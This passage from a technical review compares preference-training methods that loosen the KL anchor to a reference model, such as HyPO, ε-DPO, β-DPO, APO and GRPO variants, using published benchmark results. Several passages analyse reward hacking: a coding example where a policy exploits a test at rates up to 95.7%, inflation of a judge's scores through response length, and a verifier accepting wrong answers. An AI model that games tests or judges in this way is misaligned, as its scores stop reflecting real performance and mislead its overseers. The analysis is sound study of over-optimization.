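The best evidence for HyPO comes from Yuan and colleagues, who trained the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO, keeping every other setting the same. The policy ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs as labeled after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. HyPO also raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.9% to 28.5%, or from 24.3% to 28.8% after adjusting for the judge's bias toward long responses. Compared head to head, HyPO beat DPO 55.9% of the time. Supplementing DPO with ordinary training on the preferred responses, an obvious alternative,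 raised the adjusted win rate only to 26.1% and did not change the unadjusted rate.

This run tested loosening only mildly because it used β = 0.01. At that value, labels with 90% agreement shift the optimal margin by 220 nats, so a reference margin of −30 would hardly matter at the optimum. The policy was evidently far from the optimum, since it still misranked 40% of pairs. In practice, HyPO changed how much weight disagreement pairs received during training. A pair with Δref = −30 starts with a weight of 0.57 under HyPO and 0.50 under DPO. The experiment therefore shows that giving disagreement pairs modestly more weight improves a chat model, according to a judge model. It provides little evidence about a run at β = 0.1, where the same pair would start at 0.95 under HyPO and DPO's anchor would restrain the policy much more.

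It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on giving more weight to disagreement pairs in particular, because FocalPO, one of Yuan and colleagues' baselines, gives less weight to pairs that the policy misranks and still beats DPO by a similar amount. Averaged over the four AlpacaEval scores for the two Llama-3 models, DPO scored 32.1, FocalPO 35.3 and HyPO's clipping alone 36.8.

### The headline gain

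Yuan and colleagues' best-known figure is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across twelve scores from two benchmarks and four models. The largest improvement, 76%, is a rise from 7.9 to 13.9.

The version of HyPO behind this figure also uses a reference model already trained on preferences with SimPO, and its loss subtracts a further 10 nats from every pair's margin, which Yuan and colleagues call a home advantage. On the Llama-3 models, the full method scored 8.9 points above DPO on average. Removing both additions lowered the score by 4.2 points, so clipping accounts for a little over half of the gain. Most of the rest came from the better reference model.

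HyPO also outperformed DPO on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, on Qwen-2.5-7B and on a second preference dataset. However, all of these scores come from a judge model, so changes that appeal to the judge's biases can count as gains. On Mistral-Instruct, full HyPO raised the unadjusted win rate from 31.4% to 47.9% but the length-adjusted rate only from 35.1% to 38.9%. Much of the unadjusted gain probably came from longer responses, which is the closest thing to reward hacking in the published results. On Llama-3-Instruct, by contrast, the length-adjusted rate rose by more than the unadjusted one.

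### Mathematics and other abilities

Yuan and colleagues also ran the trained models on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and factual accuracy. Full HyPO had the highest average in three of the four settings. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, full HyPO raised Llama-3-Base's score from 31.5 to 42.8, while DPO raised it to 37.9.

Mathematics went the other way. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

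| | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 34.6 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 44.1 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | 50.3 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 74.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 70.3 |

HyPO scored below the starting model in all four settings and below DPO in three. These results contradict Yuan and colleagues' summary that HyPO maintains or improves performance on every task. One would expect these losses if a weaker anchor lets the policy drift away from skills that the preference pairs do not exercise. SimPO, which has no anchor, also reduced performance on both Instruct models.

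The evidence is suggestive at best. The largest gap between HyPO and DPO, 5 points on Llama-3-Base, arose because DPO improved while HyPO stayed about level. The 3.2-point gap on Llama-3-Instruct is a little under two standard errors on a test of 1,319 problems. HyPO's reference model in these runs had been trained with SimPO, so the policy may have lost mathematical skill by staying close to the reference rather than by moving away from it. Running the same tests on the clipping-only version would distinguish between these explanations.

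### AMaPO: pushing on whatever the policy still gets wrong

In HyPO, the pairs to loosen are fixed before training starts because the reference model never changes. In *AMaPO* (AAAI 2026), Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) instead base the choice on the policy's own mistakes. They criticize DPO much as Yuan and colleagues do, for putting effort into pairs that the policy already ranks correctly and too little into pairs that it ranks wrongly.

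AMaPO has no reference model. It scores each pair by β times the difference in average log-probability per token between the preferred and rejected responses, then compares the score with the batch average. The target margin is zero for pairs above the average and β · e^g for pairs below it, where g grows with the pair's distance below the average. The gradient weight is σ(target − score).

The weight changes abruptly at the batch mean. In a batch whose scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, with β = 3, the value that worked best, a pair just above the mean gets a weight of 0.27 and a pair just below it gets 0.88. A pair with a score of −1, which the policy misranks, has a target of 22 and a weight of practically 1. HyPO's weight on a disagreement pair falls below one half once the policy ranks the pair as labeled, but AMaPO's stays high until the pair's score reaches the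 batch mean. AMaPO would therefore give a mislabeled pair the most weight for as long as the policy ranked it against its label.

The published results show no sign of such damage, though they could easily miss it. On Llama-3-8B-Base, AMaPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.4%, compared with 22.0% for SimPO and 18.2% for DPO. Deng and colleagues also used RM-Bench, whose hard cases pair a better answer in a worse style with a worse answer in a better style. A policy that had learned to reward style would fail these cases, and all of the policies failed most of them. AMaPO ranked 25.4% correctly, SimPO 23.3% and DPO 15.0%. Stronger correction of misranked pairs did not make the policy more dependent on style here, although SimPO had already achieved most of the improvement over DPO. On Mistral-Instruct, AMaPO did slightly worse than SimPO on the hard cases.

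Evidence for the adaptive margin is mixed. Removing the scaling that adapts it lowered the win rate on Llama-3-8B-Base from 26.3% to 20.7% but raised it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 46.1% to 47.2%. In AMaPO, β sets how hard training pushes the model, not how strongly the model is anchored. When Deng and colleagues raised β beyond about 3, the preferred responses became less likely and the model degenerated. They say noise in the preference data could affect their batch-average target, but they did not vary the noise.

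*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) describes a rule that goes beyond loosening the reference penalty and pushes the policy away from the reference model's default answer. The loss adds a penalty on the response that the reference model would produce by choosing the most likely token at every step, but only while the policy misranks the pair.

### Evidence from the loosened pairs themselves

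Yuan and colleagues tracked the average policy margin on held-out disagreement pairs, which rose faster and further under HyPO than under DPO. This confirms that the method works as designed, but the measure treats every label as correct, so movement toward a bad label counts as success. Yang and colleagues tracked the share of training pairs on which the policy had improved on the reference model but still preferred the rejected response. Many pairs stayed in that state under DPO, and few did under Constrained Preference Optimization. Neither group reports KL divergence, safety behavior or reward hacking on disagreement pairs.

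In their conference slides, Yuan and colleagues warn that training without a reference model's trusted region can lead to over-optimization and the loss of basic language ability. HyPO uses such an objective on nearly half of its data and relies on the rest for stability. They also concede in the paper that if the labels are very noisy and the reference model is right to disagree, HyPO "may arguably amplify noise compared to DPO". The derivation above shows that the policy then moves |Δref| further toward the wrong answer, so the error is largest where the reference model most strongly favored the right one. Yang and colleagues likewise note that adhering more strictly to preference data can amplify its biases.

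The closest experiment on a separate group of pairs comes from *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026). It concerns a different kind of conflict, where the preference label favors one response and a separate score favors the other. The experiment varied the average weight on these pairs from 0 to 1 and measured how far the score drifted during DPO training. Across six domains, drift rose steadily with the weight. Removing the conflict pairs reversed the drift but also prevented most of the learning. On four of the datasets, the policy kept only 7% to 41% of DPO's gain in the probability of the preferred response, and on a summarization dataset it ended up below the starting model. The paper therefore recommends an intermediate weight, near the point where the drift changes sign. Drift was negligible on PKU-SafeRLHF, the group's only safety dataset.

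## ε-DPO and β-DPO: setting the penalty pair by pair or batch by batch

ε-DPO and β-DPO vary β but, unlike HyPO, keep the reference margin on every pair. β-DPO's rule raises β where the policy has already moved furthest toward the preferred response, whereas ε-DPO usually lowers it there.

### The two effects of β

In DPO, β controls how far the policy will eventually move and also how hard each pair pushes it. Write m for Δθ − Δref, the distance in nats by which training has shifted the policy's margin on a pair. The optimum derived earlier is m = logit(p)/β, so a lower β allows a more distant one. The gradient that drives the policy there has size

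β · σ(−β · m).

The second factor is the gradient weight that HyPO changes. The first factor weights all pairs equally if they share one β, but not if β varies. At the start of training, m is zero and the gradient is β/2, so halving β halves the gradient.

If two pairs both have 90% label agreement, but one has β = 0.1 and the other has β = 0.05, the second pair's optimum is twice as far from the reference model (44 nats instead of 22), but the initial push toward it is half as strong. Raising β strengthens the push when β · m is below about 1.28 and weakens it above that. At β = 0.1, this threshold is at m of about 13 nats.

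This explains why papers contradict each other about β. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a high β as conservative, while *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that a high β produces stronger updates and a low β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The second description fits early training, and the first fits the optimum. SP²DPO sets β as high as 0.3 for pairs with a clear difference in quality, such as a safety failure, and as low as 0.03 for doubtful or trivial pairs. Early in training, the clear pairs have the most influence, as intended. At the optimum the order reverses. With 90% agreement, the policy would move 7 nats on a pair with β = 0.3 and 73 nats on a pair with β = 0.03.

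Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured both effects in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The final KL divergence was 0.54 nats per token at β = 0.01 and rose to 0.83 at β = 0.002. At still lower values it fell again, and at the lowest the policy hardly left the reference model. Kruzhilov explains the pattern by assuming that learning on a pair effectively stops once its gradient falls below some tolerance τ, which gives

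m = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

With the tolerance τ at 0.0006, close to the fitted value, the policy does not move if β is below 0.0012. It moves 424 nats at β = 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. So in this set-up, a lower β still loosens the anchor over the range most developers use. The tolerance depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so the turning point will differ in other set-ups.

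Kruzhilov ran these tests with plain gradient descent. Most developers use adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients and so cancel much of the effect of a uniform change in β. These optimizers receive only the combined gradient for a batch, so they cannot cancel differences between pairs within it. A pair with twice the β of its neighbors therefore starts with twice the influence under any common optimizer.

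The DPO loss depends only on the product β · m, so it is a poor guide to how far the policy has moved. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback whose validation losses were nearly identical, although one had about three times the KL divergence of the other. Their length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates differed by about 14 percentage points. A developer who watches only the loss could miss that the policy has moved far on pairs with a lowered β.

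### β-DPO: a higher β for larger margins

Wu and colleagues first tested how data quality changes the effect of β. They used Anthropic-HH, a set of about 170,000 human-labeled dialogues in which the two responses are often similar, and a second version in which a small model wrote the rejected responses, so that the difference in quality was usually obvious. On the original data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. On the second version, raising β improved results. Wu and colleagues concluded that β should be low when the two responses are close in quality and high when the difference is obvious, to prevent overfitting.

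They estimate how easy a pair is from its implicit reward margin M, which is β₀ · m, where β₀ is the starting penalty strength. The per-pair version of their rule is

β = β₀ · (1 + α · (M − M₀)),

where M₀ is a running average of M and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and M₀ = 1. A pair with M = 2 gets β = 0.15, and a pair with M = 0 gets 0.05. A pair with M = −1.5 gets −0.025, and a negative β reverses the training, so that the loss falls as the policy moves toward the rejected response. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out this flaw in the batch version of the rule, but single pairs have more extreme margins than batch averages and should trigger it more often.

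The per-pair rule did worse than a fixed β. Wu and colleagues mixed the two versions of the data and compared three ways of setting β. When 10% of pairs had obvious differences, DPO with a fixed β won 50.2% of comparisons, the per-pair rule 49.2% and the batch rule 57.7%. At 40%, the figures were 29.2%, 16.8% and 34.9%. The per-pair rule also widened the spread of margins, which Wu and colleagues attribute to extreme values of β on outliers. They therefore adopted the batch rule, which replaces M with its batch average.

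This is a rare direct comparison of per-example and batch anchoring on the same data, and the per-example version performed worse. Its rule gave the lowest β to pairs on which the policy had moved least or had moved against the label. Wu and colleagues suspect that the most negative margins come from labeling errors. The result fits the concern about loosening the penalty on such pairs, but it could equally reflect the negative values of β, or the smaller updates that a low β gives to pairs the policy has not yet learned.

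β-DPO also filters out outliers. From each batch it draws 80% of the pairs, favoring those with margins near the running average. On Anthropic-HH with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the batch rule alone raised the win rate from 51.5% to 55.2%, filtering alone raised it to 53.4%, and the two together reached 57.1%. In a separate test of filters, the best choice was to discard the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, which Wu and colleagues consider the likeliest to have flipped labels.

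### ε-DPO: testing a slightly higher and a slightly lower β

ε-DPO does not use a formula based on the margin. For each pair, it estimates what the policy would look like with a slightly different β and checks whether the change would separate the two responses more clearly. Lee and colleagues proceed in four steps.

1. They take the current β and form a lower value, β/(1 + ε), and a higher one, β/(1 − ε).
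2. They estimate the policy for each value from the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. The logits for the lower β are (1 + ε) times the policy's minus ε times the reference model's, which moves the estimate further from the reference. For the higher β they are (1 − ε) times the policy's plus ε times the reference model's. DPO already computes both sets of logits, so the estimate requires no extra pass through either model.
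3. They compare the policy margin Δθ at the three values of β. If it rises steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower β. If it falls steadily as β falls, the pair gets the higher β. Otherwise β stays the same.
4. They update the policy with these values, then set the starting β for the next batch to their average.

For small ε, differentiating the formula in the second step simplifies the test. At each token of a response, the policy's next-token distribution has some KL divergence from the reference model's. The simplified test compares m with the sum of these divergences along the preferred response minus their sum along the rejected one. ε-DPO lowers β when m is larger, meaning that the policy has shifted toward the preferred response by more than its general drift along the two texts would explain.

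Suppose β and ε are both 0.01, m is 10 nats and the drift difference is 2. Lowering β raises the estimated margin by 0.01 × (10 − 2) = 0.08 nats, and raising β reduces it by about the same amount. The pair's β therefore drops to 0.0099.

The reference margin affects this test only through m. Unlike HyPO, which singles out disagreement pairs, ε-DPO loosens the anchor on pairs where the policy has already learned the label, whether or not the reference model initially agreed with it.

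At ε = 0.01, the value Lee and colleagues chose for their main results, β can differ by at most about 2% between any two pairs in a batch. The baseline can drift much further because each batch starts from the previous batch's average β. One pass through UltraFeedback takes about 475 batches. If 60% of pairs in each batch got the lower value and 40% got the higher one, β would end at about 40% of its original value. If every pair got the lower value each time, β would end below 1% of its original value. In either case, the baseline would fall for all later pairs, including those on which the test favors a higher β.

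### Opposite decisions about the same pairs

Lee and colleagues applied their test to policies they had trained with ordinary DPO on Anthropic-HH. The pairs where the test lowered β had larger implicit reward margins, on average, than those where it raised β. β-DPO's rule instead raises β for larger margins and lowers it for smaller ones.

When β · m is well above 1.28, lowering β both strengthens the push and moves the optimum further from the reference model. On pairs with large margins, ε-DPO therefore loosens the anchor in both ways, while β-DPO's rule tightens it in both. On pairs with small margins, the two effects conflict. ε-DPO raises β, so the policy learns faster but stops sooner. β-DPO's rule lowers β to encourage learning on close pairs, but the immediate effect is a weaker push. Lee and colleagues think this is one reason the per-pair version of β-DPO failed.

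Lee and colleagues also object that a large margin does not show that a pair is easy. In one example, a user asks about the singer Bessie Smith's background. The preferred response only offers Wikipedia links, while the rejected one tells a long life story. They consider the label close to a mistake, yet the trained policy had a margin of 88 in favor of the preferred response. β-DPO's rule would raise β on this pair, whereas ε-DPO lowers it.

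Lee and colleagues prefer the lower value because they think raising β would increase the gradient from a bad label. That is true early in training, but at a margin of 88, β · m is far past 1.28, so a higher β would shrink the gradient. Here ε-DPO loosens the anchor on a doubtful label that the policy has already learned, which is the kind of case the concern predicts. The harm would be negligible, though, since the gradient on such a pair is almost zero and β changes by only 1%.

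ε-DPO helps in a second example. A user asks how to bake baguettes, the preferred response gives instructions, and the rejected one recommends a guide but never provides it. The trained policy had a margin of −43 on this pair, so training had moved it strongly toward the worse response. β-DPO's rule would lower β and weaken the correction, whereas ε-DPO raises β. But ε-DPO would also raise β for a mislabeled pair with the same margins, because its test can't detect whether the label is right.

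### Win rates on Llama-3-Instruct

Lee and colleagues also compared ε-DPO with TR-DPO, which Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues presented in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024). TR-DPO keeps β fixed and moves the reference model toward the current policy during training. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model at fixed intervals, and a soft update blends the two after every step. The table gives percentage win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

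| | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | – |
| TR-DPO, hard updates | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| TR-DPO, soft updates | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

ε-DPO had the highest length-adjusted score and the highest score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. On Mistral-7B-Instruct it raised the length-adjusted rate from 26.8% to 35.6%, but the Arena-Hard score only from 16.3% to 17.2%. The lead over β-DPO is larger than the benchmark's sampling error, which is about 0.8 points per score. However, Lee and colleagues copied the other methods' results from earlier papers, while they chose ε-DPO's learning rate and ε from a search over four and three values.

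Per-pair anchoring probably did not produce the gain. Lee and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, so each pair affected the policy once, with a β within about 1% of the baseline. Differences that small seem unlikely to add six points to a win rate. The drifting baseline is a more plausible cause, because it can change β severalfold for all pairs. A run that gave every pair ε-DPO's average β at each step would separate the two explanations, but Lee and colleagues did not include one. They found that a larger ε made both KL divergence and win rates rise faster during training, which fits either explanation.

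The win rates therefore say little about the danger of uneven loosening, because ε-DPO's loosening is nearly even within each batch.

### Divergence against performance

A method can raise win rates just by moving further from the reference model. To check for this, Lee and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic-HH with DPO, ε-DPO and both versions of TR-DPO, at four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. They plotted each trained model's KL divergence from the reference against its win rate, which is how often an automatic ranking model ranked its responses above the preferred responses in the data. ε-DPO reached a higher maximum win rate than DPO. TR-DPO diverged more than either and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same divergence.

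This counts against the concern, because if ε-DPO had used much of its extra freedom to fit bad labels, its performance per nat of divergence should have dropped. TR-DPO, by contrast, loosens the anchor without checking whether a pair benefits. After a hard update, m returns to zero on every pair. With β = 0.1, a pair that had m = 30 before the update then has a gradient weight of 0.5 instead of 0.05, so the pairs that have moved furthest get the largest increase.

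However, the comparison was somewhat unfavorable to TR-DPO because Lee and colleagues used hard updates every 128 steps. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' own tests on Anthropic-HH, with a different model, TR-DPO only tied with DPO at that interval, winning 39.8% of comparisons and losing 40.0%. It won 41.8% and lost 34.2% with updates every 512 steps, but won 29.6% and lost 51.0% with updates every 64 steps. Loosening the anchor quickly hurt results there, and even faster updates made training unstable in other runs.

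Gorbatovski and colleagues also reported a better trade-off for TR-DPO than Lee and colleagues found. On 150 provocative prompts, GPT-4 rated responses for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. As divergence from the original model grew, DPO's ratings began to fall earlier than TR-DPO's, and at high divergence TR-DPO scored better. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to DPO shifting probability away from both responses in a pair and toward text unlike the training data. Moderate loosening can therefore reduce over-optimization in some set-ups. The team also ran two automated jailbreak attacks, which try to make a model answer harmful requests. Both succeeded at least 94% of the time against every DPO and TR-DPO model and their close variants, so the success rates were too high to reveal any difference in safety.

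None of these curves can show which prompts account for the divergence. In the coding example, a plot of average KL against average gold reward would have made loosening the penalty on 5% of the prompts look better than applying it evenly, even though the policy cheated almost every time on those prompts.

Lee and colleagues tracked divergence during training on Llama-3 with KL(π_ref‖π), which weights each response by the reference model's probability instead of the policy's and so is less sensitive to new behavior. In the coding example, a policy that exploits the test 12.9% of the time has a divergence of 0.51 nats under the usual KL(π‖π_ref) but only 0.13 under KL(π_ref‖π). At an exploit rate of 95.7%, the figures are 6.4 and 3.1 nats.

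### Larger differences between pairs

SP²DPO tests per-pair variation better than ε-DPO because its values of β vary by a factor of ten. He, Zhou and colleagues had three language models judge each UltraFeedback pair in advance, rating how large the difference in quality was and how confident they were in the label. A pair's β rises with the product of the two ratings. For comparison, the researchers drew each pair's β at random from the same range.

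| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted (%) | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.8 | 39.0 | 30.7 |
| Random β for each pair | 6.0 | 39.4 | 32.0 |
| β from the judges' ratings | 6.8 | 41.0 | 34.2 |
| Best single β | 7.5 | 41.1 | 34.8 |

Using the judges' ratings gave better results than using random values on all three models, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so it matters which pairs get which β. But the standard version of the method did not beat DPO with a well-chosen single β on any of them. Some single-judge versions did slightly better than DPO on Qwen and Gemma, but only after He, Zhou and colleagues picked the best of several versions using the same benchmark. They ran no dedicated safety test, although the method places particular emphasis on safety failures.

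Rho's method, MADPO, leaves β fixed and adjusts the loss on each pair. It first trains a reward model on the preference data, then uses the difference h between the two responses' rewards. Where h is small, MADPO makes the policy learn a stronger preference than the reward model found, and where h is large, a weaker one. At the optimum,

β · m = c · h,

where c is above 1 for small differences and below 1 for large ones. At c = 3, a difference of 1 makes the policy move as far as DPO would for a difference of 3. This loosens the anchor where the evidence for a preference is weakest.

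On a Reddit summarization task, MADPO's margin of wins over losses was 31 to 35 points against DPO and 2 to 11 against β-DPO. Most of the gain came from strengthening weak preferences. A policy trained with that part alone beat the starting model by 80 to 83 points, compared with 42 to 45 for DPO. These figures, like HyPO's, come from a judge model.

MADPO partly protects against bad labels. If the reward model moderately favors the rejected response, the pair's weight falls sharply, to 2% of its DPO weight when h = −2 and c = 3. Beyond a threshold, however, the weight returns to 1, so the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly get their full DPO weight. Rho introduced the threshold to prevent unstable training and tested it by inverting the labels on 30% of pairs. Gradients stayed as small as under DPO, but the test did not measure how many of the false labels the policy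 learned.

### DualLoop-DPO and a safety test

*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) presents DualLoop-DPO, which combines a batch rule with a KL controller. The batch rule multiplies a baseline β by 1 + 4H, where H measures the model's uncertainty on the current batch, so H = 1 raises β fivefold. This is meant to make the policy learn more from uncertain examples. The KL controller acts more slowly. It tracks a running average of KL divergence and raises the baseline when the average exceeds its target, by about 1% per step if divergence is twice the target.

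The two loops rely on opposite effects of β. The fast loop raises it to strengthen learning, and the slow loop raises it to limit drift. In a short run, β · m may never reach 1.28, and the slow loop could then increase the drift it is supposed to control. The run was very short, with about 300 preference pairs and 120 training steps on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Chai then tested DualLoop-DPO on 200 Anthropic-HH prompts chosen to probe safety, and two language models judged which of two responses was safer. DualLoop-DPO won only 30.5% of comparisons with the starting model. Models trained with a fixed or gradually changing β also lost to the starting model, and DualLoop-DPO beat them 83.3% and 79.8% of the time, respectively. On general helpfulness prompts from UltraFeedback, however, DualLoop-DPO beat the starting model 87% of the time.

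The judges thus rated the model more helpful but less safe after a small amount of preference training, and a controller with a low target for average KL did not prevent the decline in safety. Uneven anchoring is unlikely to be the cause, since the fixed-β model did worse. A more likely cause is the training data, which came from UltraFeedback and did not focus on safety.

The rankings among the DPO variants are less reliable than the loss to the starting model. The two judges agreed only modestly beyond chance. On UltraFeedback prompts, one preferred DualLoop-DPO to β-DPO 91% of the time and the other 64%. In an earlier test on 50 prompts, the best fixed-β model beat the starting model 92% of the time according to one judge and 84% according to the other. DualLoop-DPO beat the starting model about as often, which is hard to reconcile with its 86% win rate against the fixed-β model. Chai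 used one random seed and no human raters.

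## Weaker penalties on hard problems and critical tokens in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own answers, so a method can estimate how hard a problem is by counting the wrong ones. One recent method weakens the KL penalty on hard problems, and another weakens it on tokens where the reference model is uncertain. Both use a verifier, a program or model that checks answers automatically.

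### How GRPO uses a verifier

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy generates a group of responses to each problem, and the verifier typically scores a correct response 1 and a wrong one 0. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.6 and the others get −0.4 each. If seven are correct, each of them gets +0.4. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the problem provides no learning signal.

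Many earlier RLHF methods subtract the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO puts it directly in the loss, so it does not affect the advantages. A developer can therefore change the penalty's weight, β, for one response without changing the advantages of the others in its group.

GRPO estimates the KL divergence from the sampled tokens, using ρ − log ρ − 1 for each token, where ρ = π_ref/π. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects this formula because its gradient is biased. Differentiating the original formula shows that, on freshly sampled responses, its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), which penalizes new behavior less than the intended divergence does. In the earlier coding example, the optimal policy under that penalty at β = 0.1 uses the exploit 80% of the time, compared with 12.9% under the intended penalty. Halving β raises the 80% rate only to 90%. (These figures leave out the division by the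 standard deviation, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does.) A run with the original formula may therefore have little protection against a rare exploit even before anyone loosens the penalty.

### APO: a weaker penalty on rare correct answers

In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text as input. They first ran GRPO with and without the KL penalty. Without it, the model learned mathematical reasoning faster but later lost some of the gain, and it did worse on general image-understanding tests.

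Their method, Asymmetric Policy Optimization (APO), tries to get both benefits by weakening the penalty only on correct answers to hard problems. Let d be the share of sampled answers that are wrong. Each correct answer then gets the penalty strength

β · (1 − e^(e·(d − 1))),

where e is about 2.718. Wrong answers keep the full β, as do answers to problems that every sample solves. With eight samples per problem, the number that Hong and colleagues used, the formula gives these values:

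| Correct answers out of 8 | Penalty on each correct answer | Average penalty over the group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.91β | 0.92β |
| 4 | 0.74β | 0.87β |
| 2 | 0.49β | 0.87β |
| 1 | 0.29β | 0.91β |

A lone correct answer gets the largest reduction, but the average over the group barely changes.

The difficulty d measures how hard a problem is for the current policy, not for the reference model. APO therefore weakens the penalty while the policy is learning a new behavior and restores most of it once the policy can solve the problem, even if the reference model would still fail.

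The ablation compares accuracy on two tests of mathematical reasoning with images.

| | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO, full penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, penalty adapted to difficulty | 66.1 | 40.1 |
| Complete APO, which also discourages long wrong answers | 66.2 | 41.6 |

The adaptive penalty beat both the full penalty and no penalty. On MathVista it scored 5.6 points higher than the full penalty, a surprisingly large gain for a change that lowers the average penalty within a group by at most 14%. Either which answers get the reduction matters a great deal, or some of the difference is noise. Its score of 66.1 is also the peak that Hong and colleagues report for this variant during training, so the table may compare each variant's best checkpoint, chosen by its score on the same benchmark.

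Loosening the penalty further did not help. Hong and colleagues also tried the linear rule β · (1 − d), which gives a lower penalty at every difficulty. It peaked at 63.5 on MathVista, and its scores fluctuated more during training.

GuirlVG, described earlier, gives another reason to doubt whether the placement of the penalty explains the gain. It anchors high-reward answers more strongly, the opposite of APO's rule, and it also beat the best fixed β.

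Outside mathematics, complete APO raised the score on MMStar, a general image-understanding test, from 54.1 to 61.3, and on MMMU, which covers college subjects, from 47.6 to 48.9. The trained model therefore showed no sign of general forgetting relative to the starting model, though the training data included some general image tasks. Hong and colleagues ran the ablation only on the mathematics tests, so we don't know whether the weaker penalty lowered general scores compared with the full one. They report neither divergence nor wrongly accepted answers by difficulty.

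### Why rare passes are less reliable

A rule that loosens the penalty on hard problems tends to loosen it where accepted answers are most likely to be wrong, even if the verifier is equally accurate on every problem. Suppose the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers. On an easy problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, only 0.2% of accepted answers are wrong. On a hard problem that it solves 5% of the time, the verifier accepts 5% of answers correctly and 1.9% by mistake, so 28% of accepted answers are wrong. At a 1% success rate, 66% are wrong.

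This satisfies the first condition for concentrated harm, that the loosened examples contain more errors than the others. APO gives its weakest penalty to lone accepted answers, which come mostly from hard problems. How much this matters depends on the false-acceptance rate, which should be very low for a long numerical answer. But a random guess on a four-option question is accepted a quarter of the time. If a policy can solve 5% of such questions and guesses on the rest, 83% of its accepted answers are guesses.

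### Critical tokens: uncertainty instead of disagreement

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, adjust the penalty at each token according to the reference model's certainty. They multiply the token's KL term by J^k, where

J = (H_max − H) / H_max.

H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens, and H_max is its largest possible value. J is 1 when the reference model is certain of the next token and 0 when it considers every token equally likely. The exponent k controls how sharply the penalty falls as uncertainty rises.

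They tested the idea on addition. An 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model first learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step. Reinforcement learning then trained it on eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 49% of additions of two eight-digit numbers. Its errors typically came from a few tokens where it had to handle the extra digit but tended to treat the number as shorter. A mistake on one of these critical tokens always led to a wrong answer.

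The reference model's certainty, J, averaged about 0.13 lower on critical tokens than on the others. The main experiment used k = 150, so small differences in certainty cause large differences in the penalty. A token with J = 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty, one with J = 0.99 keeps 22%, and one with J = 0.87 keeps almost none.

The model with the weighted penalty learned eight-digit addition significantly better than the one with the standard penalty. It also kept assigning a high probability to the right choice on critical tokens, whereas under the standard penalty those probabilities often fell back to their starting values. In another test with nine random seeds, exponents from 10 to 500 gave a slight advantage, with wide error margins. An exponent of 10,000, which removes the penalty from nearly every token, reduced performance drastically.

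Part of the gain may come from the strength of the standard penalty, which had a coefficient of 5 although the reward never exceeded 1. With that coefficient, by the earlier formula for the optimum, a reward difference of 1 adds only 0.2 to the log-odds, enough to raise a choice's probability from 50% to 55%. A smaller uniform penalty might have closed much of the gap, but Vassoyan and colleagues don't report testing one.

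A reference model's uncertainty is separate from whether it agrees with the training signal. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.6, it is uncertain but agrees. In the earlier coding and mathematics examples, it disagreed confidently, giving one answer a probability of 0.999 when the training signal favored the other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and k = 150, a single token with that split would keep about 90% of its penalty. The weighted penalty would therefore still discourage both the exploit in the coding example and the correct answer in the mathematics example. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address overconfidence.

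Loosening the penalty by uncertainty should remove less protection than loosening it by disagreement, because even the full penalty does little to stop an exploit to which the reference model already assigns high probability. Ordinary prose is a harder case than addition, though, since a model is often uncertain there only because several words would do. A large exponent could therefore lift the penalty from much of the text.

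### MCPO: losses on problems the policy had mastered

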